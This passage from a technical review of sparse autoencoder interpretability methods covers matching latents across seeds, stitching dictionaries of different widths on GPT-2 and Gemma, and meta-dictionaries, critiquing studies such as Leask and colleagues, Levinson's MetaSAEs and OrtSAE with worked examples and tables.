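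Here $c$ is the decoder cosine. Dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$ gives the layer error, with $r$ as the match's overall strength relative to the first latent's:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Small departures from a perfect match add up quickly. Suppose the two latents are equally strong overall ($r = 1$):

| $c$ | $\rho$ | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.195 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 | No |

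The error is smallest when the strength ratio $r$ equals $c\rho$, where the derivative $2r - 2c\rho$ is zero. This minimum error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can only pass if $c\rho$ is at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore can't pass at this layer. It could in principle still pass the output test, since later layers might shrink the difference.

Li predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its layer error is at most 0.25. An alternative rule uses only the decoder and encoder cosines, with the fitted thresholds of 0.96 and 0.71. The table shows how many of the 2,560 predictions in each setting were wrong.

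| Wrong predictions | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cosines | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer error | 34 | 23 | 34 |

The output test itself gave different results on the two halves of the images for 28, 41 and 46 pairs, so most of the remaining errors could be noise. The layer error was also faster to compute. At layer 6 of DINOv2 it took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test, not counting the time to compute the activations. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but its advantage held up on the fresh images and on the second sample of latents.

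Most of the information seems to come from when the latents fire. With thresholds fitted on the development setting, a rule that used only $\rho$ made 41, 57 and 45 errors on the fresh images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full layer error. This fits the result of Suvorikova and colleagues that causal similarity is at most $\rho$ when the later layers are linear. But Li had already chosen these pairs for their similar directions, so this comparison doesn't show that direction is unimportant.

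The layer error can still be a poor guide to the output error for individual pairs. Li found eight clear disagreements between the two tests and checked them on 250 new images. One persisted, in the narrow DINOv2 dictionaries, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Only one encoder block and a final normalisation follow this layer, and the error was already 0.408 before the normalisation. The block must therefore have amplified a small difference between the two latents' contributions. In the linear approximation, this happens when $J$ increases the angle between the two directions.

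Accepting a bad match is worse than rejecting a good one, which only loses a usable pair. A bad match can lead a researcher to make an edit that has a different effect in the other dictionary. Li suggests using the layer error to screen pairs and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

### How far the results extend

Li's preprint is a single recent study of two vision encoders, and its figures of 12% to 70% depend on a bound that Li chose. The SAEs were trained on tokens from only 4,000 images (about a million tokens for DINOv2), repeated roughly 80 times, whereas the language-model dictionaries in earlier sections were trained on 500 million tokens or more. More varied data might produce better matches.

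The result changed only slightly when Li repeated the test on the single vector that represents the whole image, which a classifier would use, with 13% to 69% of pairs passing. It is unclear whether the latents in passing pairs also have the same meaning. Li tried to name latents after the objects they respond to in labelled images, but more than 90% of the sampled latents got no name. Among pairs in the narrow DINOv2 dictionaries where both latents had names, the names matched in all 165 passing pairs, but also in 17 of the 18 failing pairs.

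There is less evidence of this kind for language models. The comparison by Bricken and colleagues covered only one-layer models, and the substitution test by Cao and colleagues measured an average loss, which doesn't show whether any particular pair of latents has the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a closer counterpart to Li's study, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous submission under review in 2026. It compares matching methods, including cosine and optimal transport, by the effects of removing latents and substituting one for another.

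Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with different initializations on four language models. Their method weights each latent by its average squared strength and uses optimal transport to redistribute one dictionary's weights over the other's latents. The penalty for moving weight between two latents can be based on their directions, their activity or their effects. Their confidence intervals cover only the penalties based on directions and activity, and they leave the statistics of effects to a separate analysis.

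*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that learn to solve physical equations, and trains three SAEs with different seeds for each network. Latents matched across these SAEs had an average cosine of only about 0.35. A measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across seeds of the network. This stability is evidence that the networks have something in common, but it doesn't show that two SAEs of one network would lead to the same conclusions about it.

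*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that longer training makes decoder directions more similar across seeds, but that agreement in activity and function lags behind. The gains from longer training on GPT-2 were measured only by decoder cosine, so some of the additional matched latents may still not be interchangeable.

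## What does stitching show about dictionaries of different widths?

Two dictionaries that differ only in seed have the same number of latents, so in principle their latents could match one-to-one. If one dictionary is wider, it has latents left over. These might be finer versions of latents in the narrow dictionary (feature splitting) or represent information the narrow dictionary misses. Stitching tests this by inserting latents from the wide dictionary into the narrow one, or swapping latents between the two, and measuring the effect on the reconstruction.

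Bussmann and Leask introduced stitching in their 2024 forum post. A workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), followed. Leask and colleagues then used stitching for the completeness half of their case against canonical units.

### How stitching works

An SAE's reconstruction is a constant vector plus a sum of separate contributions, one per active latent, so we can build a reconstruction from any selection of latents in either dictionary. Let $A$ be the set of latents we keep from the narrow dictionary and $B$ the set we take from the wide one. The stitched reconstruction is

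$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_A + (1-\alpha)\, b_B + \sum_{i \in A} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in B} z_j d_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the constant vectors of the two decoders. Each latent keeps its own encoder row and decoder direction. The weight $\alpha$ blends the two constants according to how many latents come from each dictionary, but this matters little. Leask and colleagues found that the constants of their GPT-2 dictionaries had cosines of at least 0.997 with each other, and exchanging them barely changed the error.

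The formula suits ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, the types used in these experiments, because whether a latent fires in them depends only on its own encoder row, constant and threshold. In a TopK dictionary, a latent fires only if it is among the *k* strongest, so moving it into another dictionary could change when it fires.

The name comes from model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer share an activation space, so latents can be moved from one to the other without conversion. Moving SAEs between different models does require conversion. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) learns affine maps (a matrix plus a constant vector) from each model's activations to the other's, and uses them to rewrite the SAE's weights.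 The transferred SAEs performed worse than ones trained on the target model, but using them as a starting point for further training saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance on a pair of Pythia models.

### Novel and reconstruction latents

Stitching one latent at a time gives a direct test of whether it adds information. Let $e$ be the part of an activation that the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with strength $z$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one changes the squared error by

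$$\lVert e - z d \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(e \cdot d)$$

This is negative only if $e \cdot d$ is more than half of $z$. Over many tokens, the latent reduces the error if the narrow dictionary was missing more than half of what the latent adds. Strong activations count most in this average. If the narrow dictionary already had most of what the latent adds, the stitched dictionary includes the same information twice and its reconstruction overshoots.

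Testing every combination of latents this way is infeasible, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosine similarity as a substitute that takes little compute. A latent in the wide dictionary is "novel" if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow one is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" if it is above. The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

A simple case shows why the switch on GPT-2 might come near 0.7. Suppose an activation is just $z d$, and the narrow dictionary has one relevant latent, whose direction has cosine $c$ with $d$. At best, this latent fires with strength $cz$, which leaves a squared error of $z^2(1-c^2)$. Inserting the wide dictionary's latent, which reconstructs $z d$ by itself, changes the squared error to $z^2c^2$, because the narrow latent's contribution is now excess. This is an improvement only if $c^2$ is less than ½,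 which means $c$ is below about 0.707.

Bussmann and Leask compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel. The other 879 resemble the smaller dictionary's 768 latents and only slightly outnumber them, so most of the extra capacity at this width seems to have gone to novel latents rather than to splitting existing ones.

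One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary fire on words like "suggest" and "note" (cosine 0.35), on "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and on "protect" and "security" (0.30). Bussmann and Leask measured the squared error of both dictionaries on inputs where this latent is active and inputs where it is not:

| Dictionary | "Make sure" latent inactive | "Make sure" latent active | Difference |
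|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both dictionaries have higher error when the latent is active, but the increase is twice as large for the narrow one. The narrow dictionary's error is already 21% higher than the wide one's when the latent is inactive, and this gap grows to 31% when it is active. Only the growth in the gap can be due to the missing latent. The average over all 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern.

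This comparison favours the wide dictionary somewhat, because it uses only inputs on which one of that dictionary's own latents fires. Repeating it with reconstruction latents would show how much of the effect is specific to novel latents.

### From 768 to 12,288 latents

Inserting a reconstruction latent usually increases the error, so Leask and colleagues exchange these latents for latents in the narrow dictionary instead. They draw a graph connecting each narrow-dictionary latent to every wide-dictionary latent whose decoder cosine with it is above the threshold. They then replace the narrow dictionary's latents in each connected group with the wide dictionary's, swapping the whole group at once.

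The coloured shapes show why a whole group has to be exchanged at once. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so the graph connects it to both. "Square" is also connected to "red square", which is connected to "red", and links like these join all six properties and all nine pairings into one group. If we exchanged only "blue" and "square" for "blue square", a blue circle would lose its colour. Exchanging the whole group keeps the error at zero and reduces L0 from 2 to 1.

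This example also shows that being in the same group is weak evidence that two features are similar, since "red circle" and "blue square" share a group but are perpendicular.

Leask and colleagues trained their eight GPT-2 dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8, using 300 million tokens of web text. The table's last column shows how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations, on the same scale as the earlier 98.2% figure for GPT-4.

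| Width | L0 | Squared error | Performance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

They then moved from the dictionary with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 in four steps, doubling the width each time. In each step they first inserted the novel latents one by one, which increased L0 because more latents were active. Then they exchanged the groups of reconstruction latents, which reduced L0 on average because the wider dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both stages reduced the error on average. The steps produced a nearly continuous series of dictionaries between the trained ones, from which a researcher could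 choose a balance of width, L0 and error. A similar transition worked between two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The improvement in the exchange stage is surprising, because Leask and colleagues also report that individual exchanges usually increase the error while almost always reducing L0. Both findings can hold if a few exchanges reduce the error a lot. The order may also matter, because the inserted novel latents already overlap with some of the narrow dictionary's latents when the exchanges begin, and removing those narrow latents could correct some of the overshoot.

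Inserting all 657 novel latents reduced the error of the 768-latent dictionary by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The 1,536-latent dictionary has an error of 2.22. These published figures imply that novel latents account for roughly half of the gain from doubling the width, and the rest comes from replacing latents the narrow dictionary already had. This suggests that reconstruction latents make the shared information more accurate as well as sparser.

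Some of the gain from inserting novel latents may come from having more latents active. One comment under Bussmann and Leask's post recommends always considering error and L0 together, since it is easy to misjudge whether a lower error at a higher L0 is an improvement. This is less of a problem for the trained dictionaries, because from 3,072 latents upwards their L0 stays between 42 and 44 while the error falls by 40%.

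### Does the threshold identify new information?

The cosine threshold is useful only if it predicts what happens when a latent is inserted. Leask and colleagues tested this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how a classifier's hits and false alarms change with its threshold. They conclude that a latent's best cosine can predict whether inserting it will increase or reduce the error.

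By the counts given earlier, a threshold of 0.7 labels 69% of the latents that reduced the error as novel, and 5% of those that increased it. Using it to predict whether a latent reduces the error gives the right answer for 80% of latents, while always predicting a reduction would be right for 59%.

Most of its mistakes are helpful latents labeled redundant. One possible cause is that the L1 penalty shrinks strengths, so the narrow dictionary's latent fires below its best strength. In the simple case above, a match with a cosine of 0.8 captures 64% of the new latent's contribution if it fires at its best strength, so inserting the new latent increases the error. At three quarters of that strength, the match captures only 48%, so the insertion reduces the error. The matching latent might also fail to fire on some of the relevant tokens, which can't be determined from its decoder direction.

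The mistakes in the other direction matter more for the claim about completeness, because a latent can be labelled novel although it only combines directions that the narrow dictionary already has. Suppose a latent's direction is the sum of $n$ perpendicular directions of equal weight, scaled to length one. Its cosine with each part is $1/\sqrt{n}$:

| Parts | Cosine with each part | Label at 0.7 (GPT-2) | Label at 0.4 (Gemma) |
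|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | Reconstruction | Reconstruction |
| 3 | 0.577 | Novel | Reconstruction |
| 6 | 0.408 | Novel | Reconstruction |
| 7 | 0.378 | Novel | Novel |

A two-part combination like "blue square" passes the GPT-2 threshold by only 0.007, so a small inaccuracy in the learned direction is enough for it to be classed as novel. If the coloured shapes also have a size, large or small, then "large blue square" has a cosine of 0.577 with each of its three parts and is classed as novel, although the narrow dictionary can already represent every large blue square exactly. Inserting it into the narrow dictionary would double the reconstruction of each such object and raise the squared error from 0 to 3, the same as reconstructing nothing.

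Unequal weights or overlapping parts can change the label. If one part has as much squared weight as the other two together, the latent's cosine with that part is 0.707, and it counts as a reconstruction latent. With three equal parts, the latent's cosine with each part reaches 0.7 if the parts' pairwise cosines are at least 0.235.

The threshold can therefore identify a combination of two perpendicular parts, but not one of three equal perpendicular parts. A latent's squared cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so it cannot have a cosine of 0.7 with three of them. When a wide dictionary's latent has a cosine of 0.7 with two perpendicular directions, at least 98% of its squared length lies in the plane they span. Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents that closely match several latents in the narrower dictionary, and take this as a sign of composition. This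 evidence is strong if the narrower dictionary's latents are nearly perpendicular, but much weaker if they resemble each other.

The insertion test doesn't have this weakness. Inserting a combination that the narrow dictionary already represents well increases the error, however many parts the combination has. Only 29 of the 657 novel GPT-2 latents increased it, so combinations of this kind made up at most about 4% of them. The other 628 could still include combinations that the narrow dictionary represents badly, for instance because the latents for the parts often fail to fire. Inserting such a combination would reduce the error without adding a new direction. The counts also come from the two narrowest dictionaries, and combinations may be more common in wider ones, which have more latents available for them.

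The lower threshold for Gemma may be evidence that several latents in the narrower dictionary can together cover what a new latent adds. If a latent's best cosine is 0.5, its closest match captures only a quarter of its contribution even when firing at its best strength, so inserting the latent should reduce the error. On Gemma, inserting latents with best cosines between 0.4 and 0.7 tended to increase the error instead, and such combinations are a likely explanation. Leask and colleagues don't explain why the two thresholds differ. Measuring how well a few of the narrow dictionary's directions can jointly reconstruct each new one would be more informative than a best cosine. Their meta-dictionary, trained on a wide dictionary's decoder directions, is a step towards such a test.

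### Are narrow dictionaries incomplete?

Leask and colleagues conclude from the novel latents that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and that some of their reconstruction error comes from leaving out information, not just from representing it coarsely. Any dictionary with reconstruction error leaves something out, but stitching shows that part of what is missing takes the form of recognisable latents, such as the one for "make sure", which work when inserted on their own.

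The evidence is strongest for the narrowest dictionaries. The 768-latent dictionary has only as many latents as GPT-2 Small's activations have dimensions, far fewer than researchers normally use. The Gemma result is more relevant, because latents with low best cosines also tended to improve a dictionary of 16,384 latents. However, the wider Gemma dictionary had only a modestly lower squared error than the narrower one, 1.59 compared with 1.72.

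Two dictionaries of different widths also start from different random weights, so a latent might look novel because of the seed rather than the width. Song and colleagues make this point when they list stitching among the techniques that assume, without checking, that latents are stable and identifiable. If another run of the wide dictionary would have contained different novel latents, a list of what the narrow dictionary "misses" partly reflects one particular run.

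Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained with different seeds and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Changing the seed alone would therefore make about 6% of latents look novel, far fewer than the 43% found when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536. This control used a different width, but the gap is large enough that the seed is unlikely to explain most of the novel latents.

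The 94% figure is based only on decoder directions. When EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared two SAEs with different seeds, it required a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights and found that only 53% of latents were shared. The two figures come from different SAEs, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference. In the stitching experiments, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly latents fired, among pairs with similarities above 0.5.

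Song and colleagues' objection would matter more for the wide TopK dictionaries discussed earlier, where runs can share fewer than half of their latents. The cosine threshold would label many of the unshared latents novel even between dictionaries of equal width. Reporting the share of novel latents both between two seeds at the same width and across widths would separate the effect of the seed from the effect of width. The insertion test would also help because it measures missing information without requiring a one-to-one match, but it wouldn't show whether the same latents would be novel in another run.

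Stitching also doesn't show that dictionaries become complete at some width. The squared error was still falling at 98,304 latents, although the last doubling reduced it by less than 6%, compared with 18% for the first. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask got similar results with two dictionaries for Pythia 410M but did not test dictionaries for the outputs of MLP or attention layers.

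A more complete dictionary isn't always more useful. Leask and colleagues trained classifiers to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a product review, from a single latent. The effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight datasets. They also tested how well they could use up to 50 latents to remove one concept without damaging others. On two datasets, the scores tended to fall as the dictionaries got wider, though not steadily. One possible reason is that a wide dictionary spreads a concept over more latents, so 50 of them remove less of it. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

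## What does a dictionary learned over another dictionary's latents show?

Stitching compares each latent with its closest single match by cosine similarity, so it can miss that a latent combines several latents of a narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues look for such combinations with a meta-dictionary, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They take it as evidence that a latent is not atomic if a few of the meta-dictionary's units, called meta-latents, add up to the latent's direction.

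### Training on directions instead of activations

A meta-dictionary approximates each decoder direction $d_i$ of the finished SAE as a weighted sum:

$$d_i \approx \hat{d}_i = b + \sum_m a_{im}\,u_m$$

Here $u_m$ is the direction of meta-latent $m$, $a_{im}$ is its non-negative strength on latent $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The training set contains one example per latent, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires constantly.

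Leask and colleagues trained 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so the number of active meta-latents could vary between latents but averaged four. The training set is tiny by SAE standards, so they went through it 2,000 times. Each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), so it must describe something that many latents share.

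In the simple case of the coloured shapes, each direction in the nine-latent dictionary is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, scaled to length one. A meta-dictionary with six meta-latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs each of the nine directions exactly from two meta-latents, both at a strength of 1/√2.

This result depends on the settings. With nine meta-latents and one active at a time, a meta-dictionary could copy the nine directions, which would again give zero error but decompose nothing. Leask and colleagues use one meta-latent for every 21 latents, so their meta-dictionary cannot copy every latent's direction.

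### Results on GPT-2

The trained meta-dictionary explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues give these examples, with descriptions that a language model wrote and a person summarised:

| Latent | Active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Fame; scientists and their work; German; outer space; electricity; words with an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Words with an initial R; sporting activities; mentions of Ireland; mentions of leagues and actions in sport |
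| Android | Operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

Most of these parts make sense. Some concern spelling rather than meaning, and a few, such as Californian cities for Android, are looser associations.

To test the decompositions on more latents, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from text that activates it, then describe each meta-latent from what its latents have in common. The model was then given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five, with the other four taken from random latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance.

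The decompositions therefore carry information about what a latent responds to, but the test is fairly easy. The four wrong answers are random latents, usually on unrelated topics, so a rough idea of the subject is often enough to pick the correct one. The descriptions of a latent's meta-latents were also based partly on that latent, although it was typically one of dozens. A harder test would use wrong answers that share some of the correct latent's meta-latents, such as latents for other scientists when the correct one is for Einstein.

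Leask and colleagues also compared the meta-latents with the latents of ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations. Many meta-latents had high cosine similarity with a latent from the 3,072-latent SAE. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This gives a rough translation from a wide dictionary to a narrow one, with each latent in the wide dictionary written as a weighted sum of about four from the narrow one. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are compositions of latents in smaller ones.

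### Does this show that latents are not atomic?

The translation is far from exact, since 44.5% of the variance is unexplained. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, the explained 55.47% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between a typical latent and its reconstruction, barely above the usual 0.7 cut-off for a match. If we replaced the latent's direction with this reconstruction but kept its activation strengths the same, the error in its contribution would still be about 0.445, well above the 0.25 Li allows for two latents to count as nearly the same.

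The part of a latent that the meta-dictionary does not explain may be what makes the latent specific. The descriptions "famous", "German" and "scientist" also fit Werner Heisenberg, so they do not single out Einstein. The information that identifies him must come from the remaining meta-latents or from the unexplained part.

Leask and colleagues report no baseline with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 55% any set of directions would give. Two rough calculations suggest that random directions would give much less. A meta-dictionary could copy 2,304 of the 49,152 directions and ignore the rest, which would explain 4.7% of the variance. A random direction's best cosine with 2,304 others in 768 dimensions is about 0.14, so four of them would explain at most about 8% of the variance. Training might raise both figures, but probably not to anywhere near 55%, so the real directions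 clearly have shared structure.

A stricter baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the decoder directions. The decoder directions may be concentrated in part of the space, which would make them easier to compress even if no latent were a combination of particular others.

Latents can also share structure without being combinations of independent concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "comma" latent implicitly contains the "punctuation mark" direction, because every comma is a punctuation mark. When a general latent splits into specific ones, they all keep this common part, and a meta-dictionary can recover it. But "comma" is a special case of one concept, whereas "blue square" combines two independent ones. A decomposition into a general part plus a remainder would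 look much the same for both.

#### Directions without activity

A meta-dictionary is trained only on decoder directions, so it can't show when a latent fires. In the earlier example, the two latents, one for blue objects indoors and one for blue objects outdoors, have the same direction and would get identical decompositions, although they never fire together.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found a real pair of this kind in a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Pythia 160M. One latent fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is 0.21. In the test data they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the activations at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions made the same target word more likely, and their effects on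 the output had a cosine of 0.94. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Across the dictionaries they studied, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions.

If the Einstein latent is "scientist" plus "German" plus "famous person", the narrow dictionary's versions of those latents should be active whenever the Einstein latent is, with strengths in roughly the right proportions. Leask and colleagues compared directions and descriptions, which can't establish this. Running both dictionaries on text about Einstein would test it directly.

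#### The meta-dictionary's own settings

A meta-dictionary has its own width, sparsity level and seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents ordinary SAEs learn depend on the seed. The same could be true of meta-dictionaries, so another run might split the Einstein latent into different parts.

The coloured shapes show that this can happen even when the reconstruction is perfect. Take the six property directions, add any vector $v$ to the three colours and subtract it from the three shapes. Each colour-shape sum stays the same, because $v$ cancels:

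$$(\text{blue} + v) + (\text{square} - v) = \text{blue} + \text{square}$$

If $v$ is the sum of the three shape directions, "blue" becomes "blue plus every shape" and "square" becomes "minus circle, minus triangle". These six new directions also reconstruct all nine pairings exactly with two active at a time, and BatchTopK has no penalty on strengths that would favour the original six. The new colours have a cosine of 0.5 with the old ones, and the new shapes are perpendicular to the old shapes they replace, so every new meta-latent is an orphan at a threshold of 0.7. The nine directions therefore show that there are two kinds of part but don't determine what the parts are.

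GPT-2's meta-latents are similar to the narrow dictionary's latents even though the two come from different training data, which suggests that the meta-latents aren't completely arbitrary. Some may still depend on the seed. Training several meta-dictionaries on the same directions with different seeds and matching them with PW-MCC would measure this.

#### What "atomic" means

Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns importance to it directly, without decomposing it further "within the chosen explanatory interface", which is a weaker definition than Leask and colleagues use. An Einstein latent could be atomic in this sense for a researcher studying how a model recalls facts about people, even if its direction splits into parts. Zhang and Wang's framework has five criteria for a good dictionary: no redundant latents, no missing concepts, one concept per latent, no dead latents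 and few active latents per input. None of them requires that a latent's direction can't be decomposed, so the framework can't be used to confirm or refute Leask and colleagues' result.

Their measurements do bear on whether each latent represents one concept. They ranked latents by dominance, the latent's average share of an input's total activation. A language model then read a description of each latent and ordered three examples by how strongly they activate it. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give about 17%). The gap is small and was absent for Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries, but it suggests that the latents that matter most to an analysis are no closer to single concepts than the others.

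*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* defends the opposite view. It hypothesizes that an atomic set of features exists and derives the principle that SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable features. Under the theory, these should be the atomic features. The principle held for SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn an input into a vector.

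This doesn't directly contradict the meta-dictionary result, because the 55% is an average over all latents. Some latents could persist across widths and resist decomposition while others are combinations. Comparing how well a meta-dictionary reconstructs the stable latents with how well it reconstructs the rest would test this. Stability alone would be weak evidence that a latent is atomic, since a composite latent like "blue square" could also reappear in every dictionary above a certain width.

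### Training latents that resist decomposition

If a meta-dictionary can detect combinations, it might also help to prevent them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and a meta-dictionary together and penalises the SAE for every latent that the meta-dictionary reconstructs well. The SAE's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

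where $n$ is the number of latents, $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it falls as the meta-dictionary's error grows. With directions of length one and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a perfectly reconstructed latent has a penalty of 1, one with 55% of its squared length explained has 0.64, and one that the meta-dictionary misses entirely has 0.37.

Training alternates between ten steps that update the SAE, with the meta-dictionary frozen, and five that update the meta-dictionary. During the SAE steps, the penalty pushes each direction away from its current reconstruction. The meta-dictionary then adapts to the new directions.

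Levinson's main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and 100 million tokens. Levinson chose $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$ mainly by co-occurrence, the average size of the correlation between two latents' on-off firing patterns. The theory was that latents which blend the same concepts tend to fire together. Compared with an SAE trained alone, the best of nine settings reduced co-occurrence by 7.5% but raised the squared error by 9.3%. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction increased GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, versus 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

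The 7.5% depends heavily on the baseline. Levinson also trained four other SAEs alone, and their average co-occurrence was already lower than the baseline's. The table gives Levinson's percentages as absolute values for some of the settings.

| | Co-occurrence (× 10⁻³) | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained alone (baseline) | 2.27 | – |
| Average of four other SAEs trained alone | 2.15 | – |
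| Joint, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 2.18 | +3.5% |
| Joint, $\lambda_2 = 0.3$, $\sigma^2 = 3$ | 2.17 | +5.7% |
| Joint, $\lambda_2 = 0.3$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ (selected) | 2.10 | +9.3% |
| Joint, $\lambda_2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 2.33 | +19.6% |

The selected setting reduces co-occurrence by only about 2% compared with the four other SAEs, and every other setting has higher co-occurrence than those SAEs. Levinson reports that the four varied by only about 0.01 × 10⁻³, so the baseline is an outlier, and its higher value is unexplained. Choosing the best of nine settings by the same measure also exaggerates the reduction. Co-occurrence increased at $\lambda_2 = 1$, although Levinson says that the effect grows steadily with $\lambda_2$.

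The other main result comes from fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a description of a latent and must tell a real activating example from an altered one. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose from 0.230 for the ordinary SAE to 0.248 for the joint SAE, and 51.6% of the matched latents improved. This measure is independent of co-occurrence, but the gain is small and comes from a single pair of SAEs.

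Levinson also examined latents that the joint SAE seemed to split. One latent in the ordinary SAE fires on "too" both in "too hot" and in "me too", and the joint SAE has a separate latent for each use. The new latents were narrower but no easier to describe, with fuzzing scores of 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers.

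These examples concern a different problem from the one Leask and colleagues describe. The "too" latent fires on one sense *or* another and needs to be split, whereas a "blue square" latent fires on blue *and* square together and needs to be replaced with more general latents. Both kinds of latent could have a direction that lies between two others, so a penalty on directions can't distinguish the two problems.

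The more basic gap is that Levinson doesn't train a fresh meta-dictionary on the finished SAE. The SAE may have learned to avoid the meta-dictionary it trained against, while another could still decompose its latents. The results for Gemma 2 9B are also preliminary. The same setting improved the fuzzing score by 8.6% but had small, mixed effects on co-occurrence, and Levinson describes the results only as directional.

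#### Penalising similar directions

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler penalty that needs no meta-dictionary during training. At each training step, it randomly divides the latents into groups, finds each latent's highest decoder cosine with another latent in its group, and penalises the square of that cosine. In the coloured-shapes example, each of the nine pairings has a cosine of 0.5 with four others, so its penalty is 0.25 if all nine are in one group. The six separate properties are perpendicular, so they have no penalty.

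After training, they fit a meta-dictionary and call its explained variance the composition rate. A lower rate is supposed to mean more atomic latents. The table shows the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with 70 active latents. The Matryoshka SAE, designed by Bussmann and colleagues, trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to reconstruct activations without the larger ones.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance of activations | Composition rate |
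|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.527 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 |

OrtSAE cuts the composition rate by almost a third compared with BatchTopK, with little loss in reconstruction. The improvement at layer 12 was smaller (0.06). OrtSAE also takes less compute to train than Levinson's method or the Matryoshka SAE, because it has no second network to train or nested reconstructions to compute.

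However, the composition rate is hard to interpret as a measure of atomicity. Korznikov and colleagues use a quarter as many meta-latents as latents, so their meta-dictionary could copy one direction in four and explain about 25% of the variance without decomposing anything. Penalising similar directions also makes the dictionary harder to compress, almost by construction. A dictionary of random directions would score well too, although its latents would mean nothing. The score is therefore informative only alongside good reconstruction, which OrtSAE has. Even then, it doesn't show that the network's own features are nearly perpendicular.

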